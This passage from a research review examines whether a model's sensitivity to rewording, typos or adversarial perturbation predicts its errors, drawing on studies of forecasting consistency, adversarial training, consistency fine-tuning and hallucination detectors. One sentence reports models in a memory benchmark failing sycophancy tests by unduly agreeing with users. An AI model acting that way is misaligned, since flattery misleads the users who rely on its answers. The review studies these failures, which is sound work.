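| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 0.5 |
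| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 0.0 |

GPT-5 lost about as much accuracy to typos as Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, and lost more to paraphrasing than any of the open models. It might lose less with more reasoning, but when Romanou and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.5 reason before answering, its accuracy rose while its average loss from the worst word-level changes shrank only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

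Romanou and colleagues found that a single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, counting a ranking as changed if even one pair of models swapped places. Padding the prompt with quotation marks or blank lines disturbed the rankings most. Lunardi and colleagues found that rankings on paraphrased questions closely matched the original ones, with a rank correlation above 0.9 on every benchmark. Two differences between the studies partly explain these results. Lunardi and colleagues tested only paraphrases, while Romanou and colleagues also tested typos and stray characters. Lunardi and colleagues' models also ranged in average accuracy from 24% to 87%, so most pairs were far apart and less likely to swap places.

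Rabanser and colleagues found a weak link between accuracy and reliability among models that act as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose but overall reliability barely improved. They designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, which may help explain why their result differs so much from a correlation of 0.96. Their overall score also includes how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results, so it isn't a direct test of sensitivity to rewording.

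### Choosing between prompts

A developer who has chosen a model may still want to choose between prompts without labelled data. *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?* (Lu, Schuff and Gurevych, 2023) tests whether the prompts that make a model less sensitive also make it more accurate. It combines six language models with several prompt styles, such as a plain instruction, an instruction with background facts, and worked examples with step-by-step reasoning.

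For each input, they generated altered versions and collected the model's predictions. If *f* of the *n* + 1 predictions, including the one for the original, are the most common answer, then

sensitivity = 1 − *f*/(*n* + 1)

If a model answers "positive" to three of five inputs, counting the original and its four altered versions, its sensitivity is 0.4. Each point in the analysis was one model with one prompt, averaged over several classification and reasoning tasks. The correlation between sensitivity and accuracy was −0.88 when the models picked words at random from the most likely candidates, and −0.55 when they always picked the most likely word. Part of the stronger correlation therefore came from randomness in decoding rather than from perturbation.

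Even these figures are hard to interpret because some of the prompts contained the correct answer, as a test of an extreme case. Most of the models could copy it, which made them very accurate and almost completely insensitive to changes elsewhere in the input. Including these prompts strengthens the correlation between low sensitivity and high accuracy but doesn't show whether it holds for ordinary prompts.

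Some of the altered inputs also lost their original meaning, so they weren't perturbations in the usual sense. For example, a question about where you are likely to find a hamburger became "prime over byEL are you 'happy' hamburger?" Lu and colleagues inspected 223 altered inputs from this dataset, which was the noisiest they used, and judged 44 of them noisy.

Sensitivity can be an unreliable guide to accuracy in individual comparisons. When Lu and colleagues added background facts to the prompts for a set of common-sense questions, average accuracy rose from 51% to 61% and average sensitivity fell from 0.35 to 0.31. But for three of the six models, sensitivity and accuracy moved in the same direction, so the less sensitive prompt was also the less accurate one. GPT-3.5's sensitivity fell from 0.31 to 0.20, and its accuracy fell from 80% to 75%. The smallest model became more sensitive,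 although its accuracy rose from 26% to 76%.

### Forecasts that nobody can check yet

A measure that needs no labels would be especially useful for forecasting, because the correct answers don't exist until the events happen. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the consistency of a model's forecasts predicts their accuracy.

The language models estimated the probabilities of events whose outcomes were already known but had been decided after the models' training ended. The measure of accuracy was the Brier score, here the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always gives 50% scores 0.25.

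The researchers used ten consistency checks. One compares the probabilities a model gives to two wordings of the same question. The others compare questions that differ in meaning but are logically related. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. In the conditional check, the probability of *A* times the probability of *B* given *A* should equal the probability that both happen. If a forecaster gives a bill a 40% chance of passing the legislature and a 50% chance of becoming law if it passes, it should give a 20% chance to both happening.

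The researchers measured how far a set of forecasts breaks a rule by treating the forecasts as prices in a betting market and calculating the profit a trader could guarantee by exploiting the contradictions. They also used a measure based on statistical sampling. The table gives each measure's correlation with the Brier score across forecasters, with the betting measure first.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news articles |
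|---|---|---|
| Two wordings of one question | 0.57, 0.61 | 0.13, 0.24 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60, 0.67 | −0.36, −0.13 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92, 0.87 | 0.71, 0.69 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62, 0.85 | 0.49, 0.66 |

Sensitivity to rewording, measured by comparing two wordings, predicted bad forecasts moderately well on the first set of questions and poorly on the second. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a test of general knowledge rather than forecasting, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 on the first set and 0.38 on the second. Sensitivity was therefore about as informative as MMLU error on the first set and less informative on the second.

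The conditional check predicted accuracy much better, perhaps because it is hard to pass without relating several events to one another. A forecaster that always says 50% passes the checks on rewording and on opposites, but it fails the conditional check because 50% times 50% is 25%, not 50%. Still, the highest of 40 correlations will tend to overstate how well the method works, and Paleka and colleagues tested a limited selection of forecasters, several of which used the same model with different prompts. They excluded forecasters that did worse than always saying 50%, since including them could have unfairly strengthened the correlation. They also acknowledge that better models may simply be better at both forecasting and consistency.

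Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve GPT-4o mini's forecasts by making them consistent. They asked the model related questions and adjusted its probabilities until the contradictions disappeared. For instance, if the model gave 50% for one wording of a question and 60% for another, they moved the first forecast to about 55%. This made the forecasts more consistent on the targeted checks, but it didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks. The correlation across forecasters therefore didn't mean that making a forecaster more consistent would make it more accurate.

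### From models to single inputs

Even a perfect correlation between sensitivity and error rate across models wouldn't show whether a changed answer helps predict an error on a particular question. Suppose three models get 100, 200 and 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, and each makes the same number of errors when every question is paraphrased once. Each model must then change from wrong to right on as many questions as it changes from right to wrong.

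The table shows two possibilities. In the first, paraphrasing corrects 10% of each model's errors. In the second, it corrects 80% of them.

| | 10% of errors change | 80% of errors change |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answers, by model | 20, 40, 60 | 160, 320, 480 |
| Correlation with errors across models | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Errors caught by flagging changes | 10% | 80% |
| AUROC for the middle model | 0.54 | 0.80 |

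A hospital could use sensitivity to rank the three models correctly by accuracy in either case. If it then had a radiologist read only the X-rays whose answers changed under perturbation, it would miss 90% of the errors in the first case and 20% in the second. It could not learn which case applies by comparing the models.

Real results show a similar gap. Deng and colleagues found correlations above 0.9 across image classifiers, but label changes only modestly predicted the errors of the individual classifiers that Kalita and Singh tested. The correlations that Chen and colleagues found within tasks for language models were also much weaker than most of those across models. Averaging over hundreds or thousands of inputs makes models easier to compare, but it removes the differences between inputs that are needed to decide which answers to distrust.

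## Experiments that change sensitivity and measure clean accuracy

If the same defect causes both a model's sensitivity to perturbation and its errors on clean inputs, repairing it should reduce both. Researchers have trained image classifiers and language models to resist perturbations, then measured their accuracy on clean inputs. The training often made the models much less sensitive. Clean accuracy rose in some experiments, barely changed in others, and usually fell when the training used worst-case perturbations.

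Consistency training may improve both robustness and clean accuracy. To show that the two share a cause, the gains must exceed those of a copy that had the same extra training without the consistency objective. A drop in clean accuracy doesn't rule out a common cause, because the training can fix some errors and introduce others. Suppose a model makes 200 errors on unperturbed inputs, and training against perturbations fixes 30 of them but causes 50 new ones. The total rises to 220, although 30 of the original errors shared a cause with the sensitivity.

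### Training image classifiers on perturbed images

The simplest way to reduce a network's sensitivity is to add random noise to the training images and keep their labels. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network this way, using noise with a σ of up to 0.4. Its accuracy on noisy test images, averaged over five noise strengths, was 67.5%, compared with 40.3% for an ordinary network. Its accuracy on clean images was slightly lower, at 74.2% compared with 75.9%. Noise therefore lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by about 36 percentage points and the noise-trained network's by about 7. Training with a σ of up to 0.8 reduced clean accuracy further, to 72.4%.

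*Adversarial training* uses worst-case perturbations instead. At each step, it searches for the small change to an image that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the network to reduce its error on the changed image. Ford and colleagues found that training on either kind of perturbation also gave some protection against the other, as their formula linking the two suggests.

Both treatments made some other failures more common. On CIFAR-10 images with one common type of noise, accuracy was 59% for an ordinary network, 83% after adversarial training and 92% after training on mild noise. On images with reduced contrast, the order was reversed, with 92% for the ordinary network, 77% after adversarial training and 59% after training on mild noise. Fog also lowered the accuracy of the treated networks more. This is probably because they had learned to ignore small differences between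 pixel values, which are the only differences left in a low-contrast image. This kind of side effect could also explain some of the lost clean accuracy.

Adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy much more. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained CIFAR-10 networks against image changes of different sizes. An ordinary network classified 92.2% of clean images correctly. The table gives the size of a change as the most any colour value can move on a scale from 0 to 255.

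| Size of change | Worst-case accuracy, ordinary network | Worst-case accuracy, adversarial training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 69.9% | 89.6% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 57.8% | 86.5% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 41.9% | 79.6% |

Training against the largest perturbations raised the clean error rate from 7.8% to 20.4%. Mixing clean images into training recovered some of the lost clean accuracy but reduced worst-case accuracy by a similar amount.

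The results were better on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. When Tsipras and colleagues used only a few training images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, probably because the perturbed copies made up for missing data. With the full training set, training against small perturbations raised worst-case accuracy from 29% to 95%. Clean accuracy rose only from 99.31% to 99.36%, so removing nearly all of the network's weakness to these perturbations fixed very few of its clean errors.

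### Does resistance have to cost accuracy?

Tsipras and colleagues argue that the loss of accuracy may be unavoidable on some tasks. They built a task in which each input has one strong clue to its label and many weak ones. The label *y* is +1 or −1, and the strong clue equals *y* with probability *p*, say 95%. Each of the *d* weak clues follows a normal distribution with mean *ηy* and standard deviation 1, where *η* is small.

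Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues and *η* is 0.03. A single weak clue gives the right label about 51% of the time. The average of all the weak clues has a mean of 0.03*y* and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every weak clue by 0.06 can move the mean to −0.03*y*, which makes the sign wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

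Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can escape this trade-off on their task. If its clean error rate is at most *δ*, then against shifts of 2*η* or more

worst-case accuracy ≤ *δp*/(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 95%, a classifier that gets 99% of clean inputs right can get at most 19% right under attack. The weak clues that make the classifier sensitive also keep its clean errors rare, whereas a common cause would increase both sensitivity and clean errors.

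Stutz and colleagues object that the attack arguably changes the correct answer. After the shift, the 10,000 weak clues look just as they would for the other class, and together they far outweigh the strong clue. Anyone who knew how the inputs were generated would conclude that the shifted input almost certainly belonged to the other class, so a classifier would be right to change its answer.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reply differently in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, arguing that real image classes don't overlap in this way. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels are 0.212 apart, almost seven times the usual limit of 0.031 for worst-case changes. The other three datasets they checked were also well separated, apart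 from a few duplicates and very noisy images.

If images of different classes are always at least 2*r* apart, a classifier can label every image correctly and keep the same label after any change smaller than *r*. One such classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. A clean image is at distance zero from its own class, so it gets the right label. After a change smaller than *r*, it is still less than *r* from its own class and more than *r* from the others, so its label stays the same.

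This proves that such a classifier exists, but building it this way would require knowing every possible image in each class. In practice, Yang and colleagues' robust networks also lost accuracy. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 93.8% of clean test images correctly, while networks trained with the three most robust methods classified between 83.5% and 85.6% correctly. The adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of its clean *training* images correctly, so it could fit those images but generalised poorly to new ones.

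The researchers therefore added *dropout*, a standard remedy for poor generalisation that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, dropout raised the clean accuracy of one robust method from 91.9% to 94.1% and its worst-case accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Both kinds of failure became rarer, which is consistent with poor generalisation causing some of each. But on an ordinary SVHN network, dropout raised clean accuracy from 95.9% to 96.7% and lowered worst-case accuracy from 2.7% to 1.5%. On CIFAR-10, it raised the clean accuracy of every robust method tested, but worst-case accuracy rose for some and fell for others.

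The dispute is about whether future methods can make networks less sensitive without lowering clean accuracy. Even if they can, the common-cause claim implies that making a network less sensitive should *reduce* its clean errors, not just avoid adding to them. Adversarial training hasn't reduced them when training data is plentiful.

### Perturbing only within realistic images

Most of these experiments changed sensitivity to perturbations that produce unrealistic images. Theory suggests that this kind of sensitivity has little to do with errors on unperturbed images. Stutz and colleagues tested this directly by comparing ordinary adversarial training with a version that uses only perturbations that keep the images realistic.

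They first measured where ordinary worst-case perturbations move an image. They used artificial images of letters, generated by a known process, and searched for the realistic image closest to each perturbed one. It was almost always the original image, so the perturbation had moved the image almost straight out of the set of realistic images.

To stay inside that set, they described each image by a short list of numbers. For the artificial letters, these included the letter's rotation, size and slant. For handwritten characters, clothing and faces, a generative model learned the numbers from data. They then searched for damaging changes to these numbers instead of the pixels, and the generator turned the result back into an image. The changes they found were meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. Using a separate generator for each class helped keep the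 correct label the same.

Stutz and colleagues found that training on these realistic worst cases lowered the classifiers' clean error. They conclude that failures on such images are essentially ordinary errors found by searching. Among the image experiments, this result best supports the common-cause claim. It also fits their earlier finding that more accurate classifiers had fewer realistic failures but no fewer unrealistic ones.

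The gain may not come entirely from correcting sensitivity, because training on the generator's output also gives the classifier some information about how real images vary. The method also requires a good generator, which is much harder to get for varied photographs than for letters.

### Models that differ by chance

Sensitivity can also vary between models when nothing is done to change it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compared models whose training differed only in details such as the random seed. The models did about equally well on ordinary tests but differed on stress tests, which included corrupted images.

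These differences arose by chance, so they are less likely than a deliberate treatment to come with side effects. Whatever made one model more fragile under stress did not noticeably raise its overall error rate on ordinary inputs. It seems that models with similar ordinary accuracy can differ in some kinds of sensitivity, so a developer could not use those kinds to find the most accurate of several such models. Sensitivity and accuracy could still correlate strongly across models that differ widely in accuracy. The results also don't address whether a model's sensitivity on a particular input predicts its failure on that input.

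### Training a language model on its own majority answers

Experiments on language models usually perturb an input by changing its *template*, a fixed wording with gaps for the details of each question. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) trained models to give the same answer under every template, without using correct answers as training targets.

Their method first has the model answer each training question under all its templates. If more than half of the templates lead to the same answer, that answer becomes the target, whether or not it is right. Otherwise the method skips the question. Training then makes the target more likely under every template. The method also picks the templates under which the model gives the majority answer most confidently, and moves the model's probabilities under the other templates towards its probabilities under these. For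 example, if seven of ten templates lead to "yes", the target is "yes", and the method might pick the three of those seven under which the model is most confident.

The researchers tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on 11 classification datasets. They measured agreement between templates, and they used F1 to measure correctness. F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of a class's members that the model finds with how often the model is right when it predicts that class.

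On average, Qwen's agreement rose by 11.6 points and its F1 by 8.9, while Llama's agreement rose by 14.2 and its F1 by 8.0. Individual results varied widely, and the table shows some of them.

| Model and dataset | Agreement | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 50.9 → 77.0 | 35.4 → 70.3 |
| Qwen, ANLI R1 (whether one text implies another) | 52.3 → 78.9 | 39.2 → 58.4 |
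| Qwen, ANLI R3 (a harder version) | 52.8 → 68.7 | 31.0 → 35.8 |
| Llama, CB (also about implication) | 40.0 → 54.4 | 25.0 → 25.2 |
| Qwen, WiC (whether a word has one meaning in two sentences) | 85.0 → 87.0 | 11.5 → 10.0 |
| Llama, WiC | 59.5 → 65.1 | 35.4 → 29.8 |

On CB, Llama became much more consistent without becoming noticeably more accurate. It may have turned some unstable errors into stable ones that rewording the input can't reveal, like the hypothetical model that learned to repeat its clean answers.

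The training did more harm on WiC, where both models became more consistent and less accurate. A developer without labels would have seen only the rise in consistency. Qwen had a majority answer for 99.6% of a held-out sample of WiC questions, but those answers had an F1 of 1.2. It had probably been answering "no" to almost every question, and the method trained it to do so more consistently.

The large gains elsewhere are harder to explain. On HellaSwag, Qwen's majority answers had an F1 of about 38 on a held-out sample, barely better than its average under a single template, so copying them could hardly have raised its F1 to 70. Qwen must have learned something more general from training, perhaps how to handle this kind of prompt. In a separate test, training Qwen on 300 questions about causes and effects raised its F1 on all ten other datasets, by 11.8 points on average.

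These gains would support the common-cause claim if poor handling of prompts had been causing both the changes and the errors. But practice at choosing among fixed answers might have helped just as much without training for agreement, and Hejabi and colleagues did not train a copy of the model that way. They did try an older method that pulls the model's probabilities under all templates towards their average, which lowered Qwen's agreement by 0.4 points and raised its F1 by 1.4. Training on the majority answer alone, without the second part of the new method, produced nearly all of the gains. They also used labelled questions to choose which version of each trained model to keep, so the method wasn't entirely free of labels.

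### Combining the lessons of different templates

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, provides a fairer comparison. The models were trained with correct answers on 48 datasets, then tested on 11 datasets of kinds not seen in training. One group saw each training example under several templates in the same training step. Another group saw the same examples and templates but combined what it learned from them differently.

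In ordinary training, each template produces a *gradient*, a list of adjustments to the model's parameters that would make the correct answer more likely. The training program averages these gradients. Sadrieh found that for 57% of the parameters in one model, the adjustments from at least two templates were in opposite directions, so they partly cancelled out.

The new method, Prompt-TIES, sets the smallest fifth of the adjustments from each template to zero. For each parameter, it then adds up the remaining adjustments and averages only those with the same sign as the sum. If the remaining adjustments from three templates are +3, +2 and −4, the ordinary average is +0.33. Their sum is positive, so Prompt-TIES averages only +3 and +2, which gives an adjustment of +2.5.

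Sadrieh scored each generated answer by its overlap with the correct one and measured how much each example's score varied across templates. The table shows the results for the two smallest models, with overlap on a scale from 0 to 100. The consistency penalty in the fourth row is an older method that penalises a model when its probabilities differ between templates.

| Training | Llama 1B: score | Llama 1B: variance | Qwen 0.6B: score | Qwen 0.6B: variance |
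|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template per dataset (average of three runs) | 48.2 | 0.128 | 51.7 | 0.136 |
| Several templates, shuffled | 52.2 | 0.114 | 54.8 | 0.124 |
| Several templates in each step | 50.4 | 0.119 | 54.7 | 0.111 |
| The same, with a consistency penalty | 52.1 | 0.124 | 51.1 | 0.143 |
| The same, with Prompt-TIES | 50.0 | 0.067 | 54.1 | 0.056 |

Prompt-TIES roughly halved the variance compared with ordinary training on the same steps, but the scores fell slightly. Shuffling the templates reduced variance by only about a tenth compared with using one template, yet it raised the scores by 3 to 4 points. If sensitivity to templates caused many of the errors, the treatment that removed the most sensitivity should have removed the most errors. (Training on several templates also took more steps, although Sadrieh's initial tests found no benefit from longer training.)

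The consistency penalty was a poor test of the claim because it didn't reliably make the models consistent on new tasks. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it lowered the variance from 0.034 to 0.022 and raised the score from 64.0 to 65.5, as we would expect if the two had a common cause. On the small Qwen model, the variance rose and the score fell. Prompt-TIES also lost most of its advantage on the two larger models, for which Sadrieh trained only a small set of added parameters.

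Even the halved variance may overstate how much steadier the small models became. When Sadrieh scored them by which listed answer they gave the highest probability, rather than by the answer they wrote, Prompt-TIES reduced the variance by only 11% on Llama and 2% on Qwen. The measure also leaves out examples that a model gets wrong under every template, so if training makes a model always wrong on an example it sometimes got right, that example drops out of the average.

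Sadrieh found such a case among six questions on which the small Llama model had been especially unstable after training on shuffled templates. The Prompt-TIES version gave the same answer under every template to four of the six, and one of those four answers was wrong. Six questions are too few to show how often this happens, and questions chosen because one model was unstable on them will tend to look steadier in any other model.

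Another of Sadrieh's experiments shows that strengthening a property that correlates with higher scores doesn't necessarily raise them. Across training methods, models tended to score higher if their internal representations of different wordings of an example were closer to one another than to those of other examples. Sadrieh then trained the two small models to strengthen this pattern. It became much stronger, but Llama's score barely changed, Qwen's fell by 4.4 points, and the models' variance across templates stayed the same or rose slightly.

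## Studies that separate stable errors, unstable errors and measurement faults

Checking whether a model's answers change under perturbation can catch only its unstable errors. Researchers can easily misjudge what share of errors are unstable, because faulty scoring, bad paraphrases, random decoding and memorised questions all make answers look more or less stable than they are.

### Stable and unstable errors at similar accuracy

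In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested 16 open language models from six families on eight multiple-choice benchmarks of factual knowledge. They put each question to a model in 10 to 50 versions and calculated the probability that two random versions would get the same answer. If the probability was at least 0.8, they counted the model as consistently right or consistently wrong on that question. Otherwise they counted its answer as unstable, even if it was right in the benchmark's default version. For example, if 20 versions split 18 to 2 between two answers, the probability is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which is stable, while a split of 17 to 3 gives 0.745, which is unstable.

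The table shows two of the models on three benchmarks. TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions, Wiki-FACTOR tests whether a model can identify the true continuation of a Wikipedia passage, and Med-HALT consists of medical questions. "Changed" is the share of questions for which at least one version got a different answer.

| Benchmark | Llama2-13B-Chat: accuracy | Llama2-13B-Chat: changed | Llama3-8B-Instruct: accuracy | Llama3-8B-Instruct: changed |
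|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 33.0% | 21.8% | 39.3% | 17.1% |
| Wiki-FACTOR | 50.3% | 47.1% | 48.4% | 42.3% |
| Med-HALT | 34.8% | 60.5% | 34.6% | 31.0% |

On Med-HALT, Llama2-13B-Chat's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points across versions, yet its answers changed on about 60% of the questions. Llama3-8B-Instruct changed its answers half as often but was just as accurate, so the difference in sensitivity between the two models did not correspond to a difference in accuracy.

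These figures also put bounds on the share of errors that were stable. Llama2-13B-Chat never changed its answer on 78.2% of the TruthfulQA questions. Its error rate was 67.0%, so it was right every time on at most 33.0% of questions and wrong every time on at least 45.2%. At least two thirds of its errors therefore never changed. On Med-HALT, it kept the same answer on only 39.5% of questions, and even if all those answers were wrong, they would make up at most 61% of its errors. Ganesh and colleagues sorted the errors themselves and found the same contrast across models, with mostly consistent errors on TruthfulQA and many more unstable ones on Med-HALT.

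The likely reason is that a model repeats a falsehood it has learned but guesses when it has learned nothing, so perturbation is better at exposing guesses than learned falsehoods. Llama3-8B-Instruct consistently named Rosa Parks as the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier, but the story of Parks is far more common online. On Med-HALT, the same model's unstable answers were often numbers. When asked for the minimum number of lobes that form a permanent tooth, it chose 1, 2, 3 or 4 depending on the order of the options.

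The perturbations differed between benchmarks, which may explain part of the contrast. On TruthfulQA, the researchers shuffled six worked examples before the question. On Med-HALT, they shuffled the answer options, which can change the answer of any model that favours a particular position. Only Wiki-FACTOR had reworded text, and nobody checked whether the rewordings kept their meaning.

Some stable errors also come from faults in the benchmark. One Med-HALT question asks for a diagnosis from a picture of a rash, but the dataset doesn't include the picture. Llama3-8B-Instruct consistently chose a common childhood illness that fits the written description, which is wrong according to the answer key.

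Stable errors can become unstable when a model gets access to documents. Ganesh and colleagues added a search step that found Wikipedia passages for each question. Accuracy improved, but many consistently wrong answers became unstable because different wordings retrieved different passages. Llama3-8B-Instruct had mostly answered that a bar owner retired in 1992, but the correct year was 1989. With the search step, it gave the correct year only when the wording retrieved the right passage. The model was now right more often on this question but also more sensitive to its wording, so a check for changed answers could now reveal the error.

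Newer models have stable failures too. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of assistants that store memories about their users, compared 50 samples with paraphrased versions. Gemini 3 Pro failed every test for sycophancy, or undue agreement with the user, in both versions, so paraphrasing could not have revealed any of these failures. GPT-5.2 failed 52% in both versions, but not necessarily the same ones.

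### What hallucination detectors respond to

Ganesh and colleagues also tested whether four common scores for detecting hallucinations separate right answers from wrong ones, or stable answers from unstable ones. Two scores used the probabilities a model gave to the answer options. The third compared the model's internal representations of the question with and without the answer. The fourth was the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct.

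For each model, the study averaged a score over the right answers and over the wrong answers, which gave 16 pairs of averages. It then used a Wilcoxon test to check whether the differences within the pairs tended to go in one direction. It repeated the procedure with stable and unstable answers.

The researchers tested four scores on each of three benchmarks. At *p* < 0.05, the scores separated stable from unstable answers in 11 of 12 tests, but right from wrong answers in only six of 12. None of the four separated right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA, where most errors were stable. The researchers conclude that the detectors measure consistency rather than correctness.

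That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Averaging discards most of the information about single answers, and Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may be more predictive than their test shows. A low *p*-value shows only that the difference goes the same way in most models, not how large it is or whether wrong answers get the more doubtful scores. Many of the 16 models also belong to the same families, and all are much weaker than current ones. In Wang and Zhang's comparison of newer models on open-ended questions, several detectors had AUROCs of about 0.76 to 0.83, so such scores can track correctness well. The multiple-choice results do support the narrower conclusion that scores based on a model's doubt are poor at finding errors it makes without doubt.

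### Do right answers change less often than wrong ones?

Faghih and colleagues test this more directly with reworded questions. They report the share of questions on which a model's grade changed across wordings, separately for questions it got right and questions it didn't get right in the original wording. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1-mini. The AUROC, calculated here from those shares, measures how well a change in grade predicts failure on the original wording.

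| Benchmark | Accuracy | Grade changed, original right | Grade changed, original not right | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.9% | 26.2% | 36.0% | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | 70.6% | 30.1% | 48.3% | 0.59 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 15.7% | 44.2% | 22.6% | 0.39 |

On GSM8K, all 13 models changed their answers more often on questions they had got wrong. On TruthfulQA, nine did, and the other four were the least accurate models. But on SimpleQA, ten of the 12 models that got anything right changed their answers more often on questions they had got right.

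Grading explains at least part of this reversal. A change from one wrong answer to another leaves the grade the same, but any change to a right answer changes the grade. Counting changes in grade instead of changes in answer therefore understates how sensitive wrong answers are to perturbation, most of all when errors are common and many different wrong answers are possible.

A developer without labels could compare the answers rather than their grades, and would notice when one wrong answer replaced another. The SimpleQA figures therefore probably understate how well changed answers would predict errors on that benchmark. But they also show that correct answers on a hard benchmark are often fragile. GPT-4.1-mini's grade changed on 44% of the questions it had answered correctly, so flagging those questions would produce many false alarms.

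### How much of the variation is due to wording?

Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?*, asked how far a model's errors come from the way a problem is phrased rather than from the problem itself. They define *paraphrastic consistency* as the probability that a model is either right on both of two random paraphrases of a problem or wrong on both. If it is right on a share *θ* of a problem's paraphrases, that probability is *θ*² + (1 − *θ*)². Averaged over all problems, this gives

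paraphrastic consistency = 1 − 2 × average of *θ*(1 − *θ*)

If *A* is the model's accuracy over all paraphrases, the total variation in its results is

*A*(1 − *A*) = average of *θ*(1 − *θ*) + variance of *θ*

The first part is due to wording and the second to difficulty, the same split that Romanou and colleagues used.

Suppose three models each answer five problems in five wordings and get 20 of the 25 answers right. The total variance in correctness is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for each model, but the five errors can be spread differently across problems and wordings.

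| Wordings answered correctly, by problem | Paraphrastic consistency | Share of variation due to wording |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 5, 5, 5, 3, 2 | 0.81 | 60% |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.68 | 100% |

For the model in the middle row, *θ*(1 − *θ*) is 0.24 on two of the problems and zero on the other three. The average is 0.096, which is 60% of 0.16. All five of the model's errors are on problems that it solves in at least two other wordings, so the 60% is not the share of its errors that wording caused.

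To measure this share in real models, Srikanth and colleagues built ParaNLU, which contains 1,000 reasoning problems and 7,782 paraphrases written by people. In one task, the model decides whether a new fact makes a conclusion more or less likely. For example, a bowling ball falling into the gutter makes it less likely that the player is getting a strike. In the other task, the model picks the more plausible explanation for two events. One of the researchers checked every paraphrase, allowing small changes in meaning that left the answer the same, such as replacing "The man got a discount" with "The man saved 10% with a coupon".

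Srikanth and colleagues tested models ranging from simple word-counting classifiers to GPT-3 Curie. The best was usually RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that they had trained on the tasks. On one set of problems, it had an accuracy of 84.6% and a consistency of 90.1%, after a correction for how the researchers had chosen the problems. The variation due to wording is then (1 − 0.901)/2 = 0.050 and the total variation is 0.846 × 0.154 = 0.130, so wording accounts for about 38% of the total. The same calculation with the published figures for all four sets of problems gives 37% to 45% for RoBERTa and 43% to 58% for DeBERTa, a similar model.

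On the explanation task, the word-counting classifier was perfectly consistent but only 52.4% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers trained RoBERTa on more examples of the other task, its accuracy rose but its consistency fell, because it had at first given the same answer to every example. More pretraining on ordinary text improved both accuracy and consistency.

RoBERTa was more consistent on machine-written paraphrases than on human-written ones in three of the four sets. The machine-written versions stayed closer to the original wording, so studies that rely on them may underestimate sensitivity.

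### Why this share doesn't measure predictive power

The share of variation due to wording describes how a model's errors are spread over wordings, but it doesn't show whether the answers that change are the wrong ones. Suppose two models each answer 100 yes-or-no problems in ten wordings, and the clean version is one of the ten, chosen at random.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on how many wordings? | All ten for 90 problems, one for the other 10 | Eight for 50 problems, two for the other 50 |
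| Accuracy | 91% | 50% |
| Share of variation due to wording | 11% | 64% |
| AUROC of sensitivity | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Model A makes about nine errors on the unperturbed inputs, and each of these answers changes on one of the nine other wordings. Ninety of its right answers never change, so checking for even one change identifies the errors almost perfectly. But a developer who tried only one or two rewordings would miss most of them.

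Wording accounts for much more of the variation in Model B, but its sensitivity can't help to find errors because it is the same for right and wrong answers. In both groups, 80% of answers change on two of the nine other wordings and 20% change on eight. A figure such as RoBERTa's 38% could occur with either good or poor prediction of errors.

### Scoring that misreads correct answers

Some reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. For each of six benchmarks, they wrote 12 templates that varied the instructions and answer format but kept the questions the same. They used deterministic decoding.

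The study compared two ways of scoring answers. On multiple-choice questions, the conventional method ignores what the model writes and picks the option to which the model gives the highest probability. On open-ended questions, the conventional method uses a program to extract the answer and compare it with the key, so it may reject a correct answer phrased in unexpected words. In the other method, another language model judges whether the reply means the same as the correct answer.

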